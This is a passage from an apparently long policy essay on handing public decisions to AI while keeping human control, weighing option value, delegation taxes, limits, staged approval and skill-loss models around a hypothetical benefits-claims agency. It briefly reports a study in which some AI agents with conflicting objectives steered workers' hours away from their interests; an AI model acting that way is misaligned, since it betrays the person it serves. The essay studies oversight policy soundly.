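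Surveys of what people would pay for an AI service could also miss the concerns that made some people refuse, if they average only the prices given by those willing to pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that trust in AI was associated with whether people would pay at all, but the amount they would pay depended more consistently on the money they expected to save.

An agency can sometimes decide without knowing exactly what human control is worth. Keeping a fifth of the claims for officers costs $1 million a year, or 20 cents per adult in a state with five million adults. Legislators can't put an exact value on a reserve of trained officers, but they may well be able to say whether it is worth more than 20 cents a person. This works when the answer is obvious. If keeping control cost $200 a person, legislators would need a much better estimate of its value than anyone has.

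### When delegation changes the people who judge it

Jones's models assume that people's tastes stay the same however long they use AI, but delegation may change what people want and how well they can judge what they get.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that AI that supports professional decisions can affect both people's skill in making informed judgements and their ability to form their own values about their work. A claims officer who no longer reads files might therefore lose skill and also come to care less about an unfair refusal. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, a research centre's account of experiments on delegation, describes a similar shift. People delegated choices between their own interest and the common good but kept control of the result by writing the rules, setting the goals or choosing the training data. Even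 so, delegating appeared to change their preferences or how they would behave.

This makes it hard to evaluate a handover by asking people whether they are happy with it. Suppose 60 percent of claimants object to the agency's system before it starts and only 20 percent object five years later. They may have found the system fair, or they may no longer remember that an officer used to phone about a missing document. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

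The first survey isn't necessarily the right one just because it came before any influence from the machine, since people also misjudge things they haven't tried. The participants who kept decisions from better-performing agents seem to have overvalued the control they already had, at least if the aim was a good decision. A change of taste isn't necessarily harmful either. For example, few people today would pay for a lift operator, and it would be odd to think automatic lifts had changed them for the worse.

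It is more useful to separate the change in taste from the change in ability, because the agency can test ability. It can survey claimants before and after the handover, and check whether officers and claimants' advisers can still recognise wrong decisions. Growing satisfaction is evidence in the system's favour if the people reporting it can still tell good decisions from bad ones, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions if they have lost that ability.

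This is a reason to avoid irreversible changes, since people who come to regret a handover can correct it only if they have kept the means to do so. It doesn't settle whose values should count when people really have changed.

### Whether self-government is for trade

Some people would object to weighing benefits against control at all. Bartling and colleagues quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that the central human capabilities are valuable in themselves, not merely as means to other things. They also quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1859 that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. If governing ourselves is part of a fully human life, weighing it against $5 million can seem as improper as offering to buy a vote.

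But people can reasonably trade away something that is valuable in itself. The principals in Zurich valued control for its own sake, yet most would have given it up to an agent who worked hard enough. Showing that self-government should not be traded away therefore requires a further reason.

Selling votes is banned even though the buyer and seller may both be satisfied with the deal, because it harms other citizens, who depend on political power not going to whoever can pay for it. A director who gives up claimants' control to reduce a budget is also trading something that belongs partly to other people. So is a generation that hands over decisions in a way its children can't undo. Mill made a related argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that choice would end it.

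These reasons are strong when a handover is permanent and covers much of what people decide together, but much weaker for ordinary delegation. Citizens of a democracy have never decided one another's benefit claims, yet they don't consider themselves ruled by the claims officers who do, because they can change the law and replace the people who apply it. On this view, people may give up many decisions in exchange for a benefit, but they should keep the power to take those decisions back.

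Refusing to trade control for speed also does harm. If the agency keeps a human process that takes three months instead of one day, some claimants will fall behind on their rent while they wait, and they have a right to ask what they are getting in return. Even someone who would never trade away the power to take decisions back should want to know how to keep it with the least harm.

### What it is worth to be able to change course

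Economists can value part of that power without asking how much anyone enjoys it. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Developers who wait can still build if the area proves unimportant, but once they build, they can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be less willing to develop now, even if they don't mind risk. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

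Suppose the claims agency is planning for two years and counts a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today. It can delegate every claim and let all its officers go, which it can't reverse within the two years. That saves $5 million in the first year. In the second year, there is a 90 percent chance that the system works and saves another $5 million. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a serious fault, such as wrongly refusing thousands of disabled claimants, and that the losses come to $30 million. The expected total, in millions of dollars, is

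5 + (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 30) = 6.5

Alternatively, the agency can keep a random fifth of the claims with its officers, who stay in practice and whose decisions it can compare with the system's. That saves $4 million in the first year. By the end of that year, the agency knows whether the system works. If it does, the agency delegates everything and saves $5 million. If it doesn't, the agency withdraws the system and saves nothing in the second year, but it also avoids the $30 million loss. The expected total is

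4 + (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 0) = 8.5

The reserve costs $1 million in the first year and is worth $3 million in the second, a net gain of $2 million for the agency. If *p* is the chance of a serious fault, full delegation is worth 10 − 35*p* and the reserve is worth 9 − 5*p*. The reserve is better whenever *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3 percent, so the director only needs to know whether the chance of a serious fault is above that threshold.

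The $2 million is only the value of being able to avoid a loss, so anyone who also values control for its own sake has a further reason to keep the reserve. The calculation also leaves the final judgement to people who have seen the system at work and still have the skill to assess it. This partly addresses the worry that delegation changes the people who judge it.

The reserve is worth this much only if the agency finds out about the fault in time and can act on it. If the agency learned only after the second year whether there was a fault, it would have no reason to withdraw, and the expected total would fall to $5.5 million, less than full delegation offers. With a 10 percent chance of a fault, the reserve breaks even when the agency has a one-in-three chance of noticing the fault and withdrawing. That isn't a demanding condition, but an agency might not meet it if it never compares the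 two sets of decisions or if its officers have lost their skill despite the practice.

Withdrawing would also cost money, because the remaining officers would have to train others. The agency expects to withdraw only one time in ten, so the reserve is worthwhile as long as rebuilding the service costs less than $20 million. Rebuilding could be harder if many agencies had bought the same system and all needed officers at once.

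People can learn some of a natural area's value while leaving it alone, but an agency learns much less about an AI system by waiting, because many faults appear only when the system handles real claims. Even if the agency did learn the truth by waiting, deciding every claim by hand for the first year would bring an expected total of only $4.5 million. Option value is therefore a better argument for partial delegation than for no delegation. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that reaches a similar conclusion for whole economies. They conclude that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology when some of the harm is irreversible.

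The calculation so far has counted everyone's losses, but the director may count only the agency's. Suppose $24 million of the $30 million loss would fall on claimants who go without money they are owed, and only $6 million on the agency's budget. Counting only the budget, full delegation has the higher expected total, at $8.9 million compared with still $8.5 million for the reserve. A director who answers only for the budget would therefore let the officers go, unless the chance of a serious fault were above about 17 percent.

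## Deciding whether a tax on delegation would work

A director who answers only for the budget will delegate too much if claimants bear most of the loss when the system fails. A Pigouvian tax would charge the agency for that loss. If the benefit of delegation and the loss of control are the same act, the agency can't install something like a filter to reduce the harm separately, but the government can still tax the act itself. The agency will then delegate only the claims that save it more than the tax, which reduces both the benefit and the harm.

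### The tax at the claims agency

Suppose each delegated claim does $50 of harm to people outside the agency. Without a tax, the agency delegates all 100,000 claims, because each one saves it money. It saves $5 million and does $5 million of harm, so the net gain is zero.

With a tax of $50 per delegated claim, the agency delegates only the 50,000 claims that save more than $50. Delegating them saves $3.75 million and causes $2.5 million of harm, for a net gain of $1.25 million. The agency also pays $2.5 million in tax, but this only moves money from one public account to another.

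Now suppose an officer could remove all the harm from a delegated decision by reviewing it, at a cost of $20, and the government taxed only unreviewed decisions. The agency would rather pay $20 for a review than $50 in tax, so it would review every claim it delegated. It would delegate the 80,000 claims that save more than $20, and the net gain would be $3.2 million.

| | Claims delegated | Saving | Cost of review | Harm | Net gain |
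|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100,000 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 tax, harm can't be reduced | 50,000 | $3.75 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| $50 tax, review removes the harm | 80,000 | $4.8 million | $1.6 million | $0 | $3.2 million |

In this example, the tax is worth having even if the harm is inseparable from the benefit, but it achieves much less than it could with a safeguard. Real reviewers would miss some mistakes, so the true figure would be between the last two rows.

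The government gets the larger gain only if reviewing a claim lowers the tax on it. If it charged $50 for every delegated claim, reviewed or not, the agency would have no reason to pay for review. It would delegate 50,000 claims, and the net gain would fall back to $1.25 million. A badly designed tax can therefore lead to the same result as if the harm could not be separated from the benefit.

The government doesn't need to know the harm exactly. If the harm is $50 and can't be reduced, a tax of either $30 or $70 still produces a net gain of $1.05 million, because the agency makes the wrong choice about delegating only those claims where the saving and the harm are fairly close. But the director has to bear the cost of the tax. If the legislature raises the agency's budget to cover it, the agency will go on delegating everything.

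### A tax on layoffs

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) work out a tax of this kind for competing firms. They model an industry in which each firm decides what share of its tasks to move from workers to AI. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to their former employer's rivals.

A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to automate, and a firm that has automated a share *a* of its tasks pays an extra *ka* to automate the next one. Displaced workers replace a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

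ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

in lost sales. If *N* equal firms share those losses, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N*. It stops automating when the next task would cost it more than it saves, at

*a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*

If the firms chose together to make their total profit as large as possible, they would count all the lost sales and stop at

*a* = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*

The tax that closes this gap is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task, which is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals.

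In the paper's main illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost wages. If the wage is $100 per task, automating a task saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. When there are very many firms, each ignores almost all of the $35, and together they automate twice as much as would be best for them. With seven firms and a *k* of $100, each automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all would earn more if they each automated 35 percent. The right tax in that case is $30 per automated task.

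Foresight doesn't help these firms, because a rival's automation lowers a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, and so never changes the firm's best choice. This is called additive separability, and Davis and Whinston thought a per-unit tax would work in this case. An agreement to hold back would also fail, because each firm would gain by breaking it. If AI produces more per task than a worker does, firms also have a reason to automate to take customers from each other, and the formula gives too low a tax.

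The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, not lost control, and the right tax for each can be very different. If displaced workers immediately found equally well-paid jobs, η would be 1 and the tax would be zero. If the new jobs paid better, the tax would become a subsidy for automation. But an officer's well-paid new job doesn't help a claimant who can't find anyone to correct a wrong refusal. A monopolist would also pay no tax, because it bears all the lost sales itself, even though its customers have nowhere else to go if its system treats them badly. The formula gives no reason to tax the claims agency, which sells nothing.

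*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) studies how AI changes the wages of cognitive and manual workers, and so which kind of work people want to do. It finds that governments should subsidise AI at first and start taxing it when cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs. Nothing about human control changes at that point, so this tax would protect control only by coincidence.

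*The AI Layoff Trap* rests on strong assumptions, even as an account of demand. Its model has one industry and one period, and in the basic version the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that last assumption, the gap narrows but doesn't close. If the owners in the seven-firm example spent half their profits on the industry's products, each firm would automate about 61 percent of its tasks instead of 65.

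Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the model's single industry a conservative assumption, because layoffs actually reduce spending in every industry. But the model leaves out two effects that could offset this. Owners may spend or invest their profits in other industries, which would then gain customers, and a central bank can cut interest rates when demand falls across the economy. The model's distinctive prediction is that profits will fall while firms lay off many workers, and they acknowledge that this would take more displacement than has happened so far. They make a good case that firms can automate too much even when they fully foresee the consequences, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

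### What the government would have to measure

Lost control has no obvious unit, whereas lost sales can be measured in dollars and soot in tonnes. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax meant to change behaviour should fall on something that tracks the harm closely, that the authorities can verify and that the payer can reduce. The authorities could easily verify the number of claims, but they would find it harder to verify whether an officer really decided each one.

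Suppose the government charges $50 for every decision that no officer has approved. The agency could avoid the tax by having an officer spend ten seconds on each claim and click "approve". If an officer costs $50,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, those ten seconds cost about 7 cents. The agency would delegate all 100,000 claims and pay almost nothing, and the claimants would be no better off. Inspectors could ask how long officers spend on each file or how often they overrule the system, but an agency could tell its officers to leave files open and overrule a few decisions at random.

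Some delegated decisions are also hard to count. If the agency lets the system choose a new way to estimate self-employed applicants' income, and the change affects 8,000 people, a tax collector could reasonably count that as one decision or 8,000.

The harm also depends on which functions people hand over. Suppose half the claims depend on income and delegating each one does $10 of harm, while the other half depend on fitness for work and delegating each one does $90. The average harm is still $50. If the savings are spread evenly in both groups, a uniform $50 tax again produces a net gain of $1.25 million, but the agency still delegates 25,000 fitness claims at a net loss of $375,000. The tax also stops it from delegating thousands of income claims, which would have done little harm. Separate taxes of $10 and $90 would produce a net gain of $2.05 million.

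The government could instead make fitness for work a reserved function, meaning that a rule requires humans to decide it, and tax the other claims at $10. This would yield almost as much, $2.025 million. The tax office would have to tell the two kinds of claim apart, but it would no longer need to know whether the harm from a delegated fitness claim was $90 or $150.

Faivre and Cen point out that a gallon of cooling water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform tax on data centres' water use will be wrong in most places. The government could at least set a different rate for each region. A tax on delegation is harder to set because the harm from handing over one function may depend on whether people still perform another. If an agency lets a system either make first decisions or hear appeals, the damage is limited as long as officers still do the other. If the system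 does both, claimants can't reach a person at all. A fixed tax on each function doesn't account for this dependence.

Faivre and Cen also think that some harms, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy, should not be priced, because pricing a harm implies that a firm may do as much of it as it can afford. Someone who thinks people have a right to have a human reconsider a refusal could make the same objection to taxing the lack of human reconsideration.

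Delegation also harms the delegator, which makes the right tax harder to set. A Pigouvian tax should cover only the harm to others, which is why the layoff tax leaves out the firm's own share of lost sales. Suppose $20 of the $50 harm falls on the agency itself, because its officers lose skill that it will need later. The tax should be $30 if the director already takes that $20 into account, and $50 if the director has never thought about it. The right tax may therefore differ between two agencies with identical systems. If the government guesses wrong about the director in either direction, the net gain falls from $1.25 million to $1.05 million. That loss is modest, but it would be larger if more of the harm fell on the delegator.

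### Harm that arrives all at once

In each of these examples, each additional delegated claim does about as much harm as the one before. Some kinds of control may instead stay almost intact until delegation passes a threshold, and then collapse. A tax is poorly suited to this kind of harm, for reasons the economist Martin Weitzman set out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

Weitzman asked whether a regulator who doesn't know a firm's costs should set a price or fix a quantity. A regulator who sets a price knows what the last unit costs the firm but not how much the firm will do, while one who fixes the quantity knows only how much the firm will do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Weitzman's result that fixing the quantity is better when the firm's marginal costs are flatter than the marginal benefits to society, because a small error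 in the price then causes a large and harmful change in quantity.

For the agency, the advantage of a tax over a limit on the number of delegated claims is

σ² × (*m* − *h*) / (2*m*²)

where σ is the typical size of the regulator's error about the savings, *m* is how fast the saving per claim falls as the agency delegates more, and *h* is how fast the harm per claim rises. If the result is negative, the limit is better.

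Suppose the system is cheaper than the regulator expected, so that each claim saves $10 more and the savings run from $10 to $110. If every delegated claim does $50 of harm, *h* is zero. Under a $50 tax the agency delegates 60,000 claims, for a net gain of $1.8 million. Under a limit of 50,000 claims the net gain is $1.75 million. The tax does better by $50,000, as the formula predicts, because the agency adjusts to information the regulator doesn't have.

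Suppose delegation does no harm until officers decide fewer than 20,000 claims a year. At that point they lose the ability to judge a file, which costs $6 million to restore. The harm from delegating one more claim is zero for the first 80,000 claims, $6 million for the next one and zero after that. A regulator who set the tax equal to the measured harm of one more claim would charge nothing until officers had lost the skill.

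The regulator could try to stop delegation at 80,000 claims with a tax of $20 per claim, since it expects only 80,000 claims to save more than that. But if each claim saves $10 more than expected, the agency will delegate 90,000. It will save $5.85 million and destroy $6 million worth of skill, for a net loss of $150,000. A limit of 80,000 claims would have produced a net gain of $5.6 million, whatever the regulator believed about the savings.

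Gradual disempowerment, if it happens, could involve this second kind of harm. No single handover visibly reduces the state's need for its officials, so a tax set to match the measured harm of each handover would stay close to zero until people had lost most of their influence. By then they might be unable to increase it.

The weakness of a limit is that somebody has to know roughly where the threshold is. The agency might find its own by testing its officers, but nobody has located one for a whole state. A regulator who is unsure has to set the limit well below the likely threshold and give up some harmless savings.

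Tradable permits, as in carbon markets, are one way to limit delegation. The government would fix the total number of decisions that all agencies could delegate, and the agencies that saved the most by delegating would buy permits from the others. This suits a harm that depends on the total, such as the state's declining need for officials, but not the loss of skill, because one agency could buy enough permits to delegate everything and lose all its expertise while the total stayed the same.

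### When the developer thinks the system is safe

A regulator could charge the developer for damage after it happens instead of estimating the harm in advance, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

In their model, a company can sell an AI system in two periods. In the first, it can sell to everyone or only to a small group, as a test. In the second, it releases the system or withdraws it, using anything it has learned about the harm. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. For example, if a test on 10,000 users is certain to reveal the harm, a test on 2,500 might have a 50% chance of revealing it.

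If the company and society expect the same harm, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the company to do exactly what is best for society. But a company that is certain its system is harmless expects to pay nothing, so the tax doesn't affect its decision.

In the earlier two-year example of the claims agency, a serious fault costs $30 million, and keeping a fifth of the claims with officers as a reserve is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 3.3 percent. If the law makes the agency pay the full $30 million, a director who puts the chance at 1 percent expects $9.65 million from delegating everything and $8.95 million from keeping the reserve, and so lets the officers go. If the regulator is right that the chance is 10 percent, keeping the reserve would have been worth $2 million more, so the director made the wrong choice despite counting the full cost of a fault.

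The tax works better here if the regulator charges it in advance, based on its own estimate. If the agency had to pay $3 million (10 percent of $30 million) for full delegation, the same director would expect only $6.95 million from it and would keep the reserve.

In the model, however, a tax charged in advance can't reliably get companies to choose the right size for the first test. An optimistic company expects good news from the test, so it wants to include more people than is best for society. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the company is, but the company won't admit it because optimistic companies would pay more. If the regulator sets one rate for companies with different beliefs, some will test on too many people and others on too few.

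Companies also can't pay for damage that exceeds what they own. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by assuming that the tax in each period can't exceed that period's sales revenue. Charging companies for actual damage then fails even when everyone agrees about the risk, because a company ignores any harm beyond what it could be made to pay.

They propose approval in two stages instead. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it permits only a test and limits the number of users. After the test, it approves the system or orders the company to withdraw it. The company no longer has to share the regulator's beliefs, because it can't exceed the limit however optimistic it is. In the model this produces the best possible outcome, even when companies can't pay for large damages. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a similar arrangement in 2015,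 a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try out new products on a limited group of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

Approval does so well partly because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using society's beliefs and assume the regulator shares them, so in their model only the company can be wrong about the risk. A real regulator might be too cautious, or might come to serve the companies it regulates, a danger they acknowledge. They also say that testing and approval need a large public investment in computing and expertise.

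Loss of control is harder to test for. A trial on 5,000 claims could reveal within months that the system wrongly refuses disabled applicants, but not how well officers will judge files after five years without practice, or what will happen when every other agency has delegated too. The model also assumes that the company can withdraw the system after the test. An agency that let its officers go during the trial couldn't obey an order to withdraw. The regulator would therefore have to require the agency to keep enough officers until the second decision, and some afterwards in case a fault appeared later.

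### What the proposed AI taxes would discourage

Legislators have proposed taxes on AI for other reasons, mainly to raise money and to help people who lose their jobs. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes US proposals ranging from taxes on tokens to a tax on data centres' energy use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many more, including taxes on chips, data, robots and AI companies' revenue. Faivre and Cen see practical advantages in using taxes, because governments already know how to collect and audit them, and Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority when other laws would need more votes.

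A tax on AI would protect human control only if the easiest way to pay less of it was to keep more control. The main proposals compare as follows:

| What the government taxes | Easy ways to pay less | Likely effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Write shorter outputs, skip checks by a second AI, run a model in-house | Small, and possibly negative |
| Tasks moved from people to AI | Delegate less, or have people approve decisions unread | Positive only if inspectors can detect empty approvals |
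| Profits from AI | Report the profits elsewhere or under another name | None, unless the revenue pays for human oversight |
| Data centres' electricity | Use more efficient chips and models, or move | Almost none |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for such a tax in *Position*, and they hope it would reduce several risks, including gradual disempowerment. Their tax would be a percentage of the price of the tokens, added to what the customer pays.

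If the claims agency used $1 worth of tokens per claim, a 10 percent tax on tokens would add 10 cents, far too little to change its decision about delegating a claim when doing so saves $40. To charge $50 per claim, the government would need a rate of 5,000 percent, which would also apply to the tokens a student uses to practise French.

The number of tokens also has little to do with whether a person or the AI decides. An AI adviser that summarises a file and quotes the evidence for an officer writes hundreds of tokens, while a system that refuses the claim without explanation writes one or two. If a second AI checks the first, the agency pays the tax on both. The tax would therefore fall most heavily on some of the methods that help people keep control.

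Irwin and colleagues would also exempt tokens that businesses buy to produce something else, because taxing them could discourage investment. That makes sense if the aim is to raise money while changing behaviour as little as possible. But a bank that lets a model refuse loans would presumably not pay the tax, and its decision to delegate is the kind of behaviour that a Pigouvian tax should affect.

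Collecting the tax would be difficult too. The number of tokens in a sentence varies by model and language, and a company could under-report its count. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud-computing firms could verify the counts, that the government could charge a typical rate for each model where this fails, and that auditors could inspect the model as a last resort. They describe the first two methods as unsolved research problems, and they have no ready solution for firms that run a freely available model on their own machines.

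A tax on automated tasks targets the act of delegation much more directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that tax authorities could estimate how much a firm has automated from its payroll and its purchases of AI. This might work for layoffs, which leave a clear record, but it would work less well for loss of control, because a firm can keep its staff and still let a system make their decisions. A new company that has never employed a loan officer also has no task to move from people to AI. A tax triggered by layoffs would therefore favour it over an older bank that had replaced half its staff and kept the rest to hear appeals.

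Taxing profits from AI would raise money without changing how much firms delegate. If the government took half of what the claims agency saved through delegation, it would raise $2.5 million, the same as the $50 tax per claim. The agency would delegate all 100,000 claims, because it would keep half of the saving on each one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same for firms, because a tax on profits reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion and so leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. The government could use the $2.5 million to pay 50 officers to hear appeals, which might help claimants more than a tax that changed the agency's behaviour slightly.

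Income may also become a less reliable guide for tax policy when AI makes people's choices. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) considers workers whose AI agents choose how much they work. Two workers may earn the same amount, one because she wanted those hours and the other because an agent serving a platform pushed her into them. A tax that led both to work less would help the second worker more, but income data alone would not show the tax authority which worker had lost control of her hours. In 4,500 runs with five AI models, the models almost always chose the best option for the worker when told to serve her faithfully. When they had conflicting objectives, some still mostly chose that option, while others chose more work or less.

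Before taxing delegation, a government could remove the tax advantage it already has. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the tax as well as the wage. Faivre and Cen note that this revenue often pays for workers' pensions and health care, which displaced workers may need even more. If $4 of a firm's $50 saving is payroll tax, society gains only $46 from the handover, but the firm decides as if the gain were $50. Removing the tax advantage would be a small correction, and it wouldn't require anyone to measure lost control.

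A successful AI tax could add to one of the losses it was meant to prevent, because the more money it raised, the less the state would depend on its citizens' earnings. Irwin and colleagues see this danger and want governments to pass a token tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Passing it early would let voters decide how to spend the revenue while they still have influence, though a later government could spend it differently.

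## Setting a limit on delegation

Under a tax, each agency still decides how much to delegate, up to any amount it is willing to pay for, whereas a limit sets a maximum. In the best-known limit in climate policy, the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. That limit applies to warming rather than to energy use, so a country can double its use of electricity and still respect the limit, provided the electricity comes from sources such as sunlight and wind.

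A limit on delegation also limits the benefit. Under a law that let the claims agency delegate only half of its claims, the agency would lose a quarter of its $5 million saving if it delegated the claims that save the most, and half if it chose claims at random. Buying a different system would not recover that money.

Climate scientists also have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Tasks handed to AI have no such unit. An AI that corrects spelling and an AI that sets prison sentences have each taken over one task, but the total of two doesn't measure how much people have delegated. A regulator could manage without a common unit if there were a natural threshold beyond which human skill collapses, because it would only have to keep delegation below that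 threshold.

### A claimed collapse at 85 percent of expert skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose such a threshold. Their model follows people's skill, *H*, and the share of tasks they delegate, *D*, both between 0 and 1. *K* is the AI's skill, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change over time:

change in *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

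change in *D* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do, at a rate α, and forget at a rate β as they delegate. Learning also depends on existing skill, but a small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start again, at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of someone halfway to full skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, with a strength γ, and when others delegate, with a strength δ. *D̄* is the average share of tasks that people delegate.

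The two equations form a feedback loop. People who delegate more get less practice, so their skill falls, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate even more. Everyone therefore tends towards one of two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, 50 times for each level of AI skill. When the AI's skill was below 0.80, people kept more than 0.80 of full skill. At 0.85 they kept 0.59, at 0.90 only 0.16, and at 0.95 less than 0.05. Human skill fell fastest when AI skill was about 0.85, so Park and colleagues call that the critical threshold. When they varied their other assumptions, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

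In the equations alone, full skill without delegation stays stable until *K* reaches 1, when the AI matches an expert. People in the simulation collapse into dependence earlier because random fluctuations push some of them towards it and others follow. They also start with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. The simulation's tipping point of 0.85 may partly reflect that starting value.

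The model also provides an estimate of how much practice people need. With an AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks themselves raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but the figure is easy to misread because people still lose about 70 percent of full skill. The paper sets the threshold for a resilient population at 0.5, and of the policies it tests, only 40 percent practice raises people above that.

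This result doesn't rule out the claims agency's reserve, in which officers decide a random fifth of claims. In the simulation, everyone practises for a fifth of the time, whereas the agency's 20 reserve officers would work without AI all the time, and people in the model who delegate nothing keep learning. The agency's other 80 officers would have left or moved to different work.

### Testing the threshold

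Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to four cases, including the Turkish students and Polish doctors whose unaided results fell after they used AI. Each case supplied one figure, and the researchers calculated β from it as

β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

For the students, a 17 percent decline over four sessions gives a decay rate of 0.047 per session. But this rate comes from the formula for ordinary exponential decay, which has no threshold. One adjustable number can always fit one observation, so these cases show at most how fast skill fades. The later Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no loss to fit. The calculation for airline pilots also treats a 38 percent failure rate on a test as a 38 percent loss of skill in the average pilot.

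Park and colleagues' larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The three-parameter model accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation, and scores fell more steeply in countries where more people were online, such as Finland and Sweden. Curriculum reforms, changes in who attends school and the pandemic could also have lowered scores. Park and colleagues reply that the average had already fallen from 500 to 489 by 2018, before the pandemic, but they accept that the data can't establish a cause.

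Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about the threshold, because the collapse depends on both equations and the researchers tested only the first, taking internet adoption from outside data. Nearly all of the scores also date from before students could ask a chatbot for answers. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

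The threshold would also come too late to serve as a legal limit on AI. To measure *K*, Park and colleagues average the ratio of AI to expert scores on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a less generous estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the index and the threshold were both right, people would have been in the danger zone for years. The model could still be right even though nobody has seen a general collapse, because skills may take longer to fade and good test scores may exaggerate what an AI can do at work. But a regulator can't use a threshold that AI has already passed to decide which handovers to allow next.

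### A boundary that depends on where people start

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) finds a similar pair of outcomes, but no single threshold that applies to everyone. In its model, people also learn by practising and forget by delegating, and they adjust their reliance by comparing the AI's results with their own. The AI and a person's initial skill and reliance together determine whether that person ends up skilled or dependent. Two people with the same AI and nearly the same habits can therefore have opposite outcomes.

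The boundary is easiest to calculate for someone exactly as skilled as the AI. If *a* is the skill of both and Δ is the strength of forgetting, that person becomes dependent if they start by delegating more than this share of their tasks:

(1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* + Δ*a*)

With Δ = 2, the value in the paper's illustrations, the boundary is 33 percent when *a* is 0.5, 11 percent when it is 0.8 and 5 percent when it is 0.9. The boundary is higher for more skilled people. As AI improves, more people fall on the wrong side of it, but delegation looks successful for longer because the AI's results are so good.

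Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to data, and they present it as a guide to which effects are possible, not how large they would be. It also describes people who choose for themselves how much to rely on AI, whereas the director makes that choice at the claims agency. Still, the model gives a regulator a reason to distrust any single figure for safe AI capability, because the same system could leave an experienced officer's skill intact and prevent a trainee from acquiring it.

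A regulator can set a limit on delegation even if there is no natural threshold. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C limit on warming even though damage increases both below and above that level, and they set speed limits in much the same way. The regulator must still decide what to measure.

### Keeping some functions for people

The oldest approach is the reserved function. The regulator needs a list of functions and a way to check who decides them.

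Military force is the leading example. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". The second phrase is narrower than the first, and Bessent did not define "major". A human can also be "involved" just by approving a target that a machine chose seconds earlier.

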